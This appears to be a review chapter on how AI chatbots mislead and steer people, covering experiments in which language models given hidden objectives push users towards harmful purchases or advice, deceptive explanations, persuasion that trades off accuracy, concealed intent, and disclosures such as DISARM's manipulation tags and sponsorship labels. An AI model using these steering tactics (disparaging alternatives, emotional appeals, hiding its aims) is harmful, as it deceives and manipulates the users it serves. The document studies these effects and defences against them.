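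### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

A deceptive explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their minds. About half of the feedback was honest, and the rest called true headlines false or false ones true. One group saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while the other also read an explanation by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports the same results for headlines but larger totals (1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings) because it includes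 people who judged trivia statements.

| Change in belief, in points on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

For both kinds of headline, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect, and the explanation added the rest.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that ratings had further to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish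 that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones when both could change a rating by the same amount. The researchers also hadn't registered this comparison in advance.

Few personal traits protected people. Participants who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less affected. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to believe a wrong verdict, but adding an explanation did not significantly widen the difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more inclined to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues think this may reflect overconfidence.

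Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. For false headlines, these explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, but for true headlines the difference was not significant. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise logical flaws, though that would not help against a valid argument with a false premise. "These capsules lower blood pressure, because a trial with 5,000 patients proved that they do" contains no logical error, even if the trial never took place. Current models probably also make fewer logical errors than GPT-3 did, so readers would have fewer to catch.

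### Trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan, in *When AI Persuades*, measured how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. They define a *trust miscalibration gap*:

$$\Delta T = \bar{T}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{T}_{\text{right}}$$

The gap is users' average trust in a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation minus their average trust in the right answer with a valid explanation, both on a scale from 1 to 7. People who could tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap, so zero is not ideal, though the name may suggest it is. At zero, users trust both equally, and above zero they trust the wrong answers more.

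Each of the 205 participants saw answers to 40 multiple-choice questions, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer and gave a reason for the rating. In about 65% of cases, the reason was the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

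Across all ratings, the gap was about −0.37, so participants could tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent. The near-zero gap covers only the cases in which participants said the explanation had decided the matter. Those who spotted a mistake may have credited their own knowledge instead.

Difficulty mattered a great deal. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. There were also large differences between subjects:

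| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

The positive gap for health is worrying for users of health coaches. They also may not recognize a wrong explanation by its tone, because wrong explanations kept the most trust when they resembled neutral expert advice. Someone looking for flattery or emotional appeals could miss them.

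Younger and less formally educated participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and −0.60 for those aged 45 to 54. Fan and colleagues also describe people with high initial trust in AI as vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61 on average. But they rated right answers 5.78, so by the gap measure they were better at telling the two apart than people with less initial trust.

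All these figures measure how much trust participants felt, and none of the participants had to act on the answers. Someone might rate their trust in the coach's explanation of the capsules 5 out of 7 and still ask a pharmacist before buying any.

Studies that also looked at behaviour have had conflicting results. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) gave 162 people an unreliable system for a task where they could hardly judge its accuracy. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust than those who saw only the system's predictions, and they more often changed their own predictions to match the system's. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite when people judged whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than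 when it gave none. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions, and most people can form some opinion of a song, which may explain the different results. This would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that people are better at doubting wrong answers to easy questions.

### Harm that nobody intended

Even an explanation that contains no information may raise trust. Psychologists had found that people are more likely to comply with a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether the same is true of software. They divided 30 people into three groups and had them use a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group got real explanations, one got empty explanations and one got none. An empty explanation might be "We suggest this meal because our system selected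 it for you". The results indicated that empty explanations can produce about as much trust as real ones. But with so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

A developer could write an empty explanation without meaning to deceive anyone. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) defines its title term as harmful effects of explanations, such as misplaced trust, that designers neither intend nor foresee. It contrasts these pitfalls with dark patterns, designs that deliberately trick users.

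Their example comes from an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots fetching food for trapped space explorers across a field of rolling boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically. One justified its actions in words, another used words without giving a justification, and the third displayed only numbers. The numbers were its estimates of how good each available action was, but nobody told participants this or which number belonged to which action.

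People trusted the numbers anyway. Participants with a background in AI associated them with logical thinking and rated the robot they understood least as more intelligent. Many also thought they could act on the numbers later, although the numbers could not show why the robot preferred one action to another. Participants without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it. The researchers had presented the numbers in good faith and had not anticipated either reaction.

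Once designers know about a pitfall, they can turn it into a dark pattern. Suppose the health coach displays a "recovery index" of 0.83, which its developers consider informative but users trust without understanding. This is a pitfall, but it becomes a dark pattern if the developers learn this and keep the index because it raises trust, even though users see the same screen. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that companies could go further and use psychological data about how people misunderstand algorithms to design explanations that encourage unwarranted trust.

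### When the explanation is also the pitch

In older recommender systems, the explanation was usually a separate sentence, so researchers could remove it and see what changed. A chatbot's reply is harder to divide up. "I'd take these headphones because the battery lasts thirty hours" recommends the headphones, argues for them and appears to explain why the assistant chose them. Danry and colleagues note that the usual meaning of explainable AI becomes less clear when language models generate explanations that merely seem credible.

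Suppose a shopping assistant says it recommended a pair of headphones because of their good battery. If the battery is good but did not influence the choice, the statement is a fair argument for buying the headphones but not a faithful explanation of the recommendation. A developer who trains the assistant to sell more headphones may change its arguments and explanations together, since they are the same text.

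Efforts to make models more persuasive can also make their arguments less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, and also more persuasive than models told to use stories or moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points on a 100-point scale. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

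Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

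The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of producing so much material. If so, changing a model's goal could lead to false explanations even if nobody asked for them. For example, if a company rewarded its health coach for selling capsules, the coach might begin to misstate the evidence for them. However, the experiments were about politics, and persuasive models need not be inaccurate. In their 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate.

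A large number of claims could persuade people for several reasons, and that comparison could not separate them. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' working definitions, the first two could be rational persuasion if the claims were true and relevant. The last relies on a mental shortcut, so a coach that listed many true but minor points to exploit that shortcut could be manipulating its user without saying anything false.

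### Does this discredit explaining, or only bad explanations?

A defender of explanations could reply that misleading ones are no reason to stop explaining, just as bad medical advice is no reason for doctors to stop giving advice. Danry and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Honest feedback made people's beliefs more accurate with or without an explanation, and most of the harm came from the wrong verdicts themselves, so it would have remained without the explanations. Carli and colleagues also see some value in research on transparency, although they would give priority to making systems safe.

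But the reply assumes that people can separate good explanations from bad ones, and a user usually has only the text to go on. How much a convincing explanation tells the user depends on how often bad advice comes with one too. Let h be the share of the coach's recommendations that are good. Let a be the chance that the user finds the explanation convincing when the recommendation is good, and b the chance when it is bad. After reading a convincing explanation, the probability that the recommendation is good is

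$$\frac{ha}{ha + (1-h)b}$$

Suppose 90% of the recommendations are good, and the user finds 80% of the explanations convincing whether the recommendation is good or bad. After a convincing explanation, the probability that the recommendation is good is still 90%, so the user has learned nothing about whether to follow it. If explanations for bad recommendations convinced the user only 40% of the time, the probability would rise to about 95%. If they convinced the user more often than explanations for good ones, it would fall below 90%. Fan and colleagues' trust ratings suggest that this last case is realistic for hard questions, although the ratings don't measure how often users are convinced.

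People with relevant knowledge can do better, but many people use a health coach because they lack that knowledge. They could check the coach's claims one by one, but that may take longer than the conversation did. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Checking those claims at one minute each would take more than half an hour.

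Checking would not help with the food diary, because everything the coach says about it is true. The defender would have to call that explanation bad because of its goal, which the text does not show. To judge the advice, the user would need someone to tell them that the developers earn money whenever the user opens the app.

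## Do disclosures help people notice and resist steering?

A disclosure tells users that a system is influencing them, who benefits or which tactic it is using. For example, it could tell the health coach's user that the developers earn money each time the app opens. A disclosure protects users only if they notice it, see the advice differently and act differently as a result. Experiments with chatbots suggest that changing what people do is the hardest step, since many still choose what a system promotes even after a plain warning.

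### Why a warning might work

Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) holds that people learn how others try to persuade them and use this knowledge to deal with new attempts. A shopper who knows that salespeople invent deadlines will recognise "today only" as a sales tactic. According to Cemiloglu, Catania and Ali's *Explainable Persuasion in Interactive Design*, persuasion knowledge in this model covers the persuader's intentions and tactics, the psychological processes those tactics act on, and how effective and appropriate the tactics seem. It also covers what people themselves want from the encounter and how they could get it.

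A disclosure can fill gaps in this knowledge. The shopping assistant's customer can learn something about the retailer's intentions from a "sponsored" label, and can recognize the low-stock message as a tactic from a note on its purpose. Neither disclosure includes advice on what to do next, such as waiting until morning or asking for an alternative from another brand.

Forewarning means telling people that a persuasion attempt is coming, which may lead them to examine it more closely. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines, as creating a sense of threat, exposing people to a weakened form of the persuasion and giving them arguments against it. By that definition, a warning or label alone may not count as inoculation.

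*The feasibility and acceptability of an inoculative intervention video for gambling advertising* describes a video built on this plan. It warns that offers such as free bets can encourage impulsive and risky betting, then raises objections to the warning and answers them. *The effect of a brief intervention video on gambling advertising resistance* reports a randomised test of such a video. Over the following month, viewers reported using fewer promotional offers, while the control group's behaviour stayed about the same. Among viewers who had been using these offers, 21% stopped completely. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small.

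Reviews of older research found moderate benefits. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that put the average effect of inoculation and forewarning at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. It also cites evidence that disclosure can backfire. People may still give biased advice too much weight after learning of the bias, or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. Refusing a human adviser's advice might feel like an accusation. That pressure may be weaker with a chatbot, though people are often polite to chatbots too.

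### What people notice without help

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people resist an AI agent with a hidden objective when nobody warns them. The 233 participants rated four possible solutions to each imaginary problem, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated the solutions again. Some participants dealt with purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

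Each set had one best solution, and the others were harmful in different ways. Among the products, for example, one did not exist, one exceeded the budget, and one looked cheap but tied the buyer to continuing payments.

A neutral version of the agent was instructed to help the user. Another version had a hidden objective. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best option. A third version had the same hidden objective and a list of established manipulation tactics.

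| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table, which still leaves a large gap between the agents.

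For purchases, the list of tactics roughly doubled the share of people who mentioned an ulterior motive, but about as many switched to a harmful option as without it. More people may have been suspicious, because the researchers counted only those who mentioned ulterior motives without being asked. Still, at least three-quarters of participants in every group found the agent helpful.

Customers who watched for traditional sales tricks, such as false deadlines, might still have missed most of the steering. When discussing purchases, the agent with the list created urgency in only 3.0% of its replies and fabricated information in 3.9%. It relied far more on arousing pleasant feelings (29.8%) and on diversion (23.1%).

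The participants had nothing at stake, since the problems were imaginary and the researchers had written the opening requests. The study shows that people often miss a hidden objective. It did not test whether telling them about it would protect them, because it included no disclosures until the debriefing.

### Labels in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, tested a disclosure. Each participant used one of five versions of an online bookshop, where a fifth of the displayed books were randomly designated "sponsored". One version was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In another, a chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.

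In the other three versions, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One did so without mentioning sponsorship, and another was also instructed to keep users from noticing. In the labelled version, participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of those books.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
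|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

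Without steering, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. The persuasive chatbot tripled that share. The warning and labels lowered it by 5.7 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the warning and labels may have had a useful effect that the study could not confirm. Even a fall of 15.2 points would still have left about 46% of people choosing sponsored books, far more than with the neutral chatbot.

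Another reason for caution about this comparison is that the researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with separate groups of participants. They recruited both groups the same way but did not randomly assign people to the two versions at the same time.

Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also weaker. The chatbot that concealed its intent used fewer personal appeals and described the unsponsored books more fully. It still led twice as many people to choose sponsored books as would have by chance.

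The study measured detection accuracy as the average score of everyone in a group. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books that the system had seemed to favour, and their score was the share of those picks that were sponsored. For example, someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. Everyone who said no scored zero.

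A minority can therefore detect bias well even when the average score is low. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average they were right about 80.1% of the books they suspected, which multiplies out to the overall score of 17.9%. Most people scored zero because they reported no bias, and few scored badly because they suspected the wrong book.

The wording of the question makes the labelled group's 35.1% hard to interpret. A customer might read the "Sponsored" label, regard it as ordinary advertising and truthfully answer that they noticed no bias. That customer would score zero despite knowing which books were sponsored. The score also doesn't penalise omissions, since someone who identified one sponsored book and missed two others would score 100%.

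Much of the persuasion was in how the chatbot described books that were not sponsored, and a label on the sponsored book does not show readers that the chatbot has undersold the alternatives. Without labels, the persuasive chatbot added caveats or discouraging remarks to ordinary books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Conversations with more of this unequal treatment were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary it experimentally.

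The chatbot's tactics hardly changed when the shop added sponsorship labels. However, it sometimes used the disclosure to persuade shoppers by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

**Finding out afterwards.** Participants could keep their chosen book or take a $1 bonus instead. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. Among participants who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Most who had kept their book still wanted it, perhaps because they liked the look of it or because people tend to stick with their decisions.

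The share fell by about as much in the labelled group, whose members already knew about the sponsorship. The researchers suggest that these participants learned from the debriefing, but not from the labels, that the chatbot's arguments were attempts to persuade them. That would fit Susser and colleagues' view that notice alone is not enough.

Other labels disclose who wrote a message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found that AI-written messages about public policy were about as persuasive with a label saying an AI wrote them as without one. Readers' response may be reasonable, because they can know that an AI wrote an argument without knowing what is wrong with it or whose interests it serves.

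### Explaining persuasion to gamblers

Cemiloglu, Catania and Ali propose a fuller kind of disclosure, which they call explainable persuasion. A system would be open about its attempts to persuade, so that users could choose to be aware of them and consent to them. The disclosures would follow the persuasion knowledge model, including the parts about what users want and how they can get it.

Their example is auto-spin, a feature of online slot machines that keeps the game going without the player pressing a button each time. The explanation would inform players that auto-spin works by reducing effort, is meant to make play easier, and may interfere with impulse control. It would also mention the goal of controlling one's time and spending, and how to switch auto-spin off or limit it.

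Unlike a "Sponsored" label, this explanation gives players something to do. But it states only the most flattering purpose. Effortless play may also lead to more bets, which would benefit the operator, and the explanation leaves that out. Whoever writes a disclosure about intentions may have an interest in making them look good, and one of the three authors worked for Kindred Group, a gambling company.

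The timing of an explanation also matters. Cemiloglu and colleagues suggest that an explanation might seem more relevant once a player has passed some limit on time or money. They give the hypothetical example of Alex, who loses £300 in an hour of auto-spin, five times the usual loss for a night, and finds it hard to stop. They also warn that people may ignore explanations or find them frustrating. Advice on coping with persuasion might be unnecessary in a health app whose users have set their own goals.

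Cemiloglu, Arden-Close and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable persuasion for interactive design*, surveyed 250 people in the UK who used gambling platforms. Respondents already knew that the platforms used rewards, reminders and praise to encourage more gambling, and that these techniques could be harmful. They still agreed that explanations could help them stay in control and remind them of the risks. The survey shows that gamblers would welcome explanations, but it does not show whether explanations would change how they gamble. It also suggests that knowing about persuasion does not by itself make people stop using the platforms.

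Cemiloglu, Gurgun and colleagues (2024) then ran a 4×2 online experiment with 240 people in the UK, reported in *Explainability as a Psychological Inoculation*. They used an animated video to inoculate people against persuasive design, and their explanations were statements that disclosed persuasive intent. The disclosures made people more aware of persuasive interfaces and their risks, and strengthened their resistance. This is encouraging, but resisting persuasion in an online experiment is probably easier than stopping during a losing streak.

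Cemiloglu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Explainable Persuasion for Persuasive Interfaces*, which includes both the survey and the experiment, describes the aim as resilience against persuasion that does not fit users' own goals. On that view, a good disclosure would help Alex stop playing without making someone who uses a health coach ignore a useful reminder.

### Naming tactics during the conversation

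DISARM, an interface by Smith and colleagues, gives much more detail than a sponsorship label. After a chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupts the conversation to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels the pressure in its latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. Users go through a short tutorial before they continue.

From then on, a small tag marks each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlights the relevant words and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting the user and the hidden incentive it may serve. Users can also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that shows how many replies used such tactics and what a healthier assistant would have done.

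The researchers had interviewed 12 people about an early version. The tags were popular, and one interviewee said the tags helped them see a push they had felt but couldn't explain. Few people used a more detailed panel beside the chat, which they found overwhelming, so the researchers dropped it from the final version.

In the main experiment, 488 people rated statements such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes" from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each person then chose a question on a topic they had rated low and sent a chatbot seven to ten messages about it. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer participants towards something harmful. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. All participants faced the same manipulative chatbot, but only 238 saw DISARM.

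| Average rating after the conversation | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Size of difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the agent's objective (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| The agent had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| The agent was ethical (1–7) | 4.59 | 2.81 | 0.85 |
| The advice was biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 | 0.67 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |

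The disclosures reduced the shift in belief by 78%. They changed people's opinion of the agent's ethics and intentions more than their plans to act on its advice, so a large fall in trust need not produce an equally large change in behaviour. This may be reasonable, because a dishonest adviser can still make some good suggestions.

Disclosure afterwards was less effective here too. When the researchers revealed the agent's hidden incentive, people who had not seen DISARM lowered their rated intention to act on the advice from 4.24 to 3.63. That was still higher than the 3.23 DISARM users gave before the researchers revealed the incentive to them.

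**How users responded.** The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from DISARM users, and some messages fell into more than one category.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% | Thanking the agent for a helpful idea |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | Asking for evidence |
| Tried to redirect the agent | 24.0% | Asking about other options |
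| Expressed an emotional reaction | 7.0% | Voicing disbelief or fear |
| Challenged the agent's motives | 4.6% | Asking whether it was manipulating them |

Only eight messages told the agent to stop manipulating. The total averages about eight messages per person, so it appears to include messages sent before the first warning. Even if every challenge to the agent's motives came after that warning, they would make up only about 7% of the later messages. The researchers did not classify messages from people without DISARM, so these figures cannot show whether the disclosures made users more combative.

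Challenging the agent's motives may not be the most useful response. People who more often continued without resisting tended to shift further towards the agent's objective (a correlation of 0.28). Challenging the agent's motives had no reliable association with the direction of the shift, whereas arguing with the agent's content was associated with less movement towards the objective. But people who were harder to persuade may have argued more.

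### Detecting manipulation from text

Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan that could include one manipulative tactic and one hidden incentive. DISARM took its labels from that plan, so it did not have to infer what the agent was doing. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of disclosures separately from the accuracy of a detector. The experiment therefore shows what disclosures might achieve with access to the agent's plan. A browser extension that warned customers about a retailer's chatbot would have to infer tactics and incentives from the text alone.

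The researchers also tried to build a classifier that would identify tactics and incentives from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and they compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of cases in which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two researchers agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.352 to 0.486. Agreement between the researchers and a language model used as the classifier was barely above chance, with kappas from 0.010 to 0.106.

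An invented example shows what such a low kappa could mean for users. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are manipulative, and a detector flags 6 of them along with 36 of the 90 harmless ones. It classifies 60 replies correctly but would get 56.4 right by chance, so kappa is (0.600 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) = 0.08. The user would see 42 warnings, only 6 of them correct. After a few days, most people would probably ignore the warnings or stop trusting the chatbot.

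Steering is hard to identify partly because a sentence's wording may not reveal its purpose. "Many people find an evening walk relaxing" could be honest encouragement or an attempt to set a pleasant mood before mentioning a supplement. Careful human labellers can disagree about such sentences, and even a better language model would not have access to the coach's instructions.

The bookshop study did much better on a narrower task. Its researchers defined eleven ways of promoting or disparaging a book, such as exaggerating its appeal or giving it only a perfunctory description. Two people labelled 75 descriptions and agreed with an average kappa of 0.87. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled descriptions, and the researchers counted a tactic only if all three models found it. These labels agreed with the human ones with an average kappa of 0.88.

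The models were stronger than DISARM's persuasive agent, but the task was also easier. The labellers had the catalogue entry for each book, so they could detect when the chatbot had embellished it. They also had to identify only features of the wording, whereas DISARM's classifier had to identify hidden incentives too. Software might therefore be able to show a customer the notice "This chatbot described one product enthusiastically and the other four briefly", even if it could not identify the reason. The customer would still have to judge whether the difference was justified.

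### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that tested a disclosure or an inoculation. Their outcomes range from clicks on a book to self-reported beliefs, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What people learned | When | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The effect of a brief intervention video on gambling advertising resistance* | How gambling advertisements persuade | Before later advertisements | Use of promotional offers | Small reduction over a month |
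| Cemiloglu and colleagues (2024) | That an interface is meant to persuade | While using the interface | Awareness and resistance | Both increased |
| Gallegos and colleagues | That an AI wrote the message | With the message | Views on policy | No significant effect of the label |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, labels | Which books were sponsored | Before and during the chat | Choice of a sponsored book | 55.5% instead of 61.2%, not significant |
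| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, debriefing | The experiment's purpose and the sponsored books | After the choice | Keeping the book | About 5 points lower after persuasion |
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and hidden incentives | During the chat, after three replies | Shift in belief | 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |

The contrast between the bookshop labels and DISARM is the most striking, because both disclosures appeared during conversations with a persuasive chatbot. One likely reason for the difference is that DISARM pointed to particular words and explained how they might work on the reader, while the bookshop's label showed only whether a product was sponsored. DISARM's language was also more alarming, since customers see "sponsored" every day but few have seen a software warning that a chatbot may be manipulating them.

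DISARM was also harder to overlook, because its notice interrupted the chat and was followed by a tutorial. But the bookshop's customers received a warning in advance, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so their results don't show whether a simpler interface would have worked as well.

Resisting was also easier in the DISARM study, where people could simply leave a slider where it was. In the bookshop, they had to choose a book, and the sponsored one was often a reasonable choice. Like the other books on display, it was a highly rated title that the system had retrieved for that customer's request. The label could therefore inform someone fully without changing their choice, because they might still think the book looked good.

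The way the studies measured resistance may also have favoured DISARM. A participant who has just read several tags about manipulation can guess that the researchers hope to see a smaller shift, and may report a smaller one. The bookshop's customers believed they would receive the book they chose, so they expected their choice to have consequences. Smith and colleagues measured whether participants planned to act on the advice, but not whether they did.

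The agents also differed. Those in the bookshop ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and were told to persuade strongly. DISARM's agent ran on a smaller model and was told to back off when users resisted. A more persistent or capable agent might have kept more of its influence after the warnings.

An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations by showing bookshop customers the "Sponsored" label, a DISARM-style account of how the chatbot had described each book, or both. Without such an experiment, the safest conclusion is that specific disclosures can reduce steering under favourable conditions, but a familiar label often leaves most of it in place.

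### Better judgement or general distrust?

A disclosure may reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence by helping people recognise its bad advice, or by making them distrust everything it says. Either effect would make people's beliefs shift less. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to show disclosures to people using an honest chatbot and check whether they still accepted its good advice.

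None of the chatbot experiments tested disclosures with a neutral chatbot. Sabour and colleagues included a neutral agent but no disclosures. The bookshop experiment had a neutral chatbot but never showed the warning and labels with it. In the DISARM study, every participant talked to the manipulative agent, so someone who rejected all of its advice would have counted as a success.

The disclosures in DISARM may have reduced trust more widely. Users who saw them rated the agent's capability at 4.09 out of 7, compared with 5.09 among those who didn't, although the disclosures were about its tactics and incentives. By the end of the study, after everyone had learned of the hidden incentive, DISARM users' average agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18, while the other group's had barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.54.

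That evidence is mixed, however, because general trust in AI also fell in the group without DISARM, and the two groups' declines did not differ significantly on the other three questions about AI assistants. Lower trust may also be more accurate, since people do encounter chatbots with commercial goals. Whether lower trust helps them depends on how often the advice they now reject would have been good.

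Testing an honest agent would also show the harm false alarms do. If DISARM had perfect information, it would have no tactics to flag in an honest conversation. A detector that relied on text would sometimes flag honest replies, and users could not easily tell these warnings from correct ones. Someone with high blood pressure might then dismiss a sound suggestion to walk after dinner because the detector had labeled the coach's encouragement as emotional pressure.

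## What do platforms explain today, and what does the law require?

DISARM, the interface that tagged a chatbot's manipulative replies, took its labels from the chatbot's plan. Outside experiments, only the company that runs a persuasive system has that kind of access to its workings. Users therefore depend on what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose. In late 2026, both voluntary and required disclosures focus on paid advertising and leave out much of what the shopping assistant does to influence its customers.

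### Ads in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. They appear only for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes how the company chooses which ads to show. The ad system uses the current conversation, the content of the ad and the advertiser's targeting choices. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. When several ads are eligible, their order depends on factors including relevance and the advertisers' bids. Users can find out why an ad appeared by choosing "About this ad" from its menu, and a settings page lists the topics used to pick their ads.

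OpenAI has explained the ranking more fully since the launch. In February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) told users that the most relevant ad would come first and did not mention bids. The help page now mentions them, but it also says the selection is based on "expected relevance and outcomes" without explaining whose outcomes it means. OpenAI's announcement for marketers, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), is clearer, stating that advertisers can have their campaigns optimised for conversions (results such as purchases).

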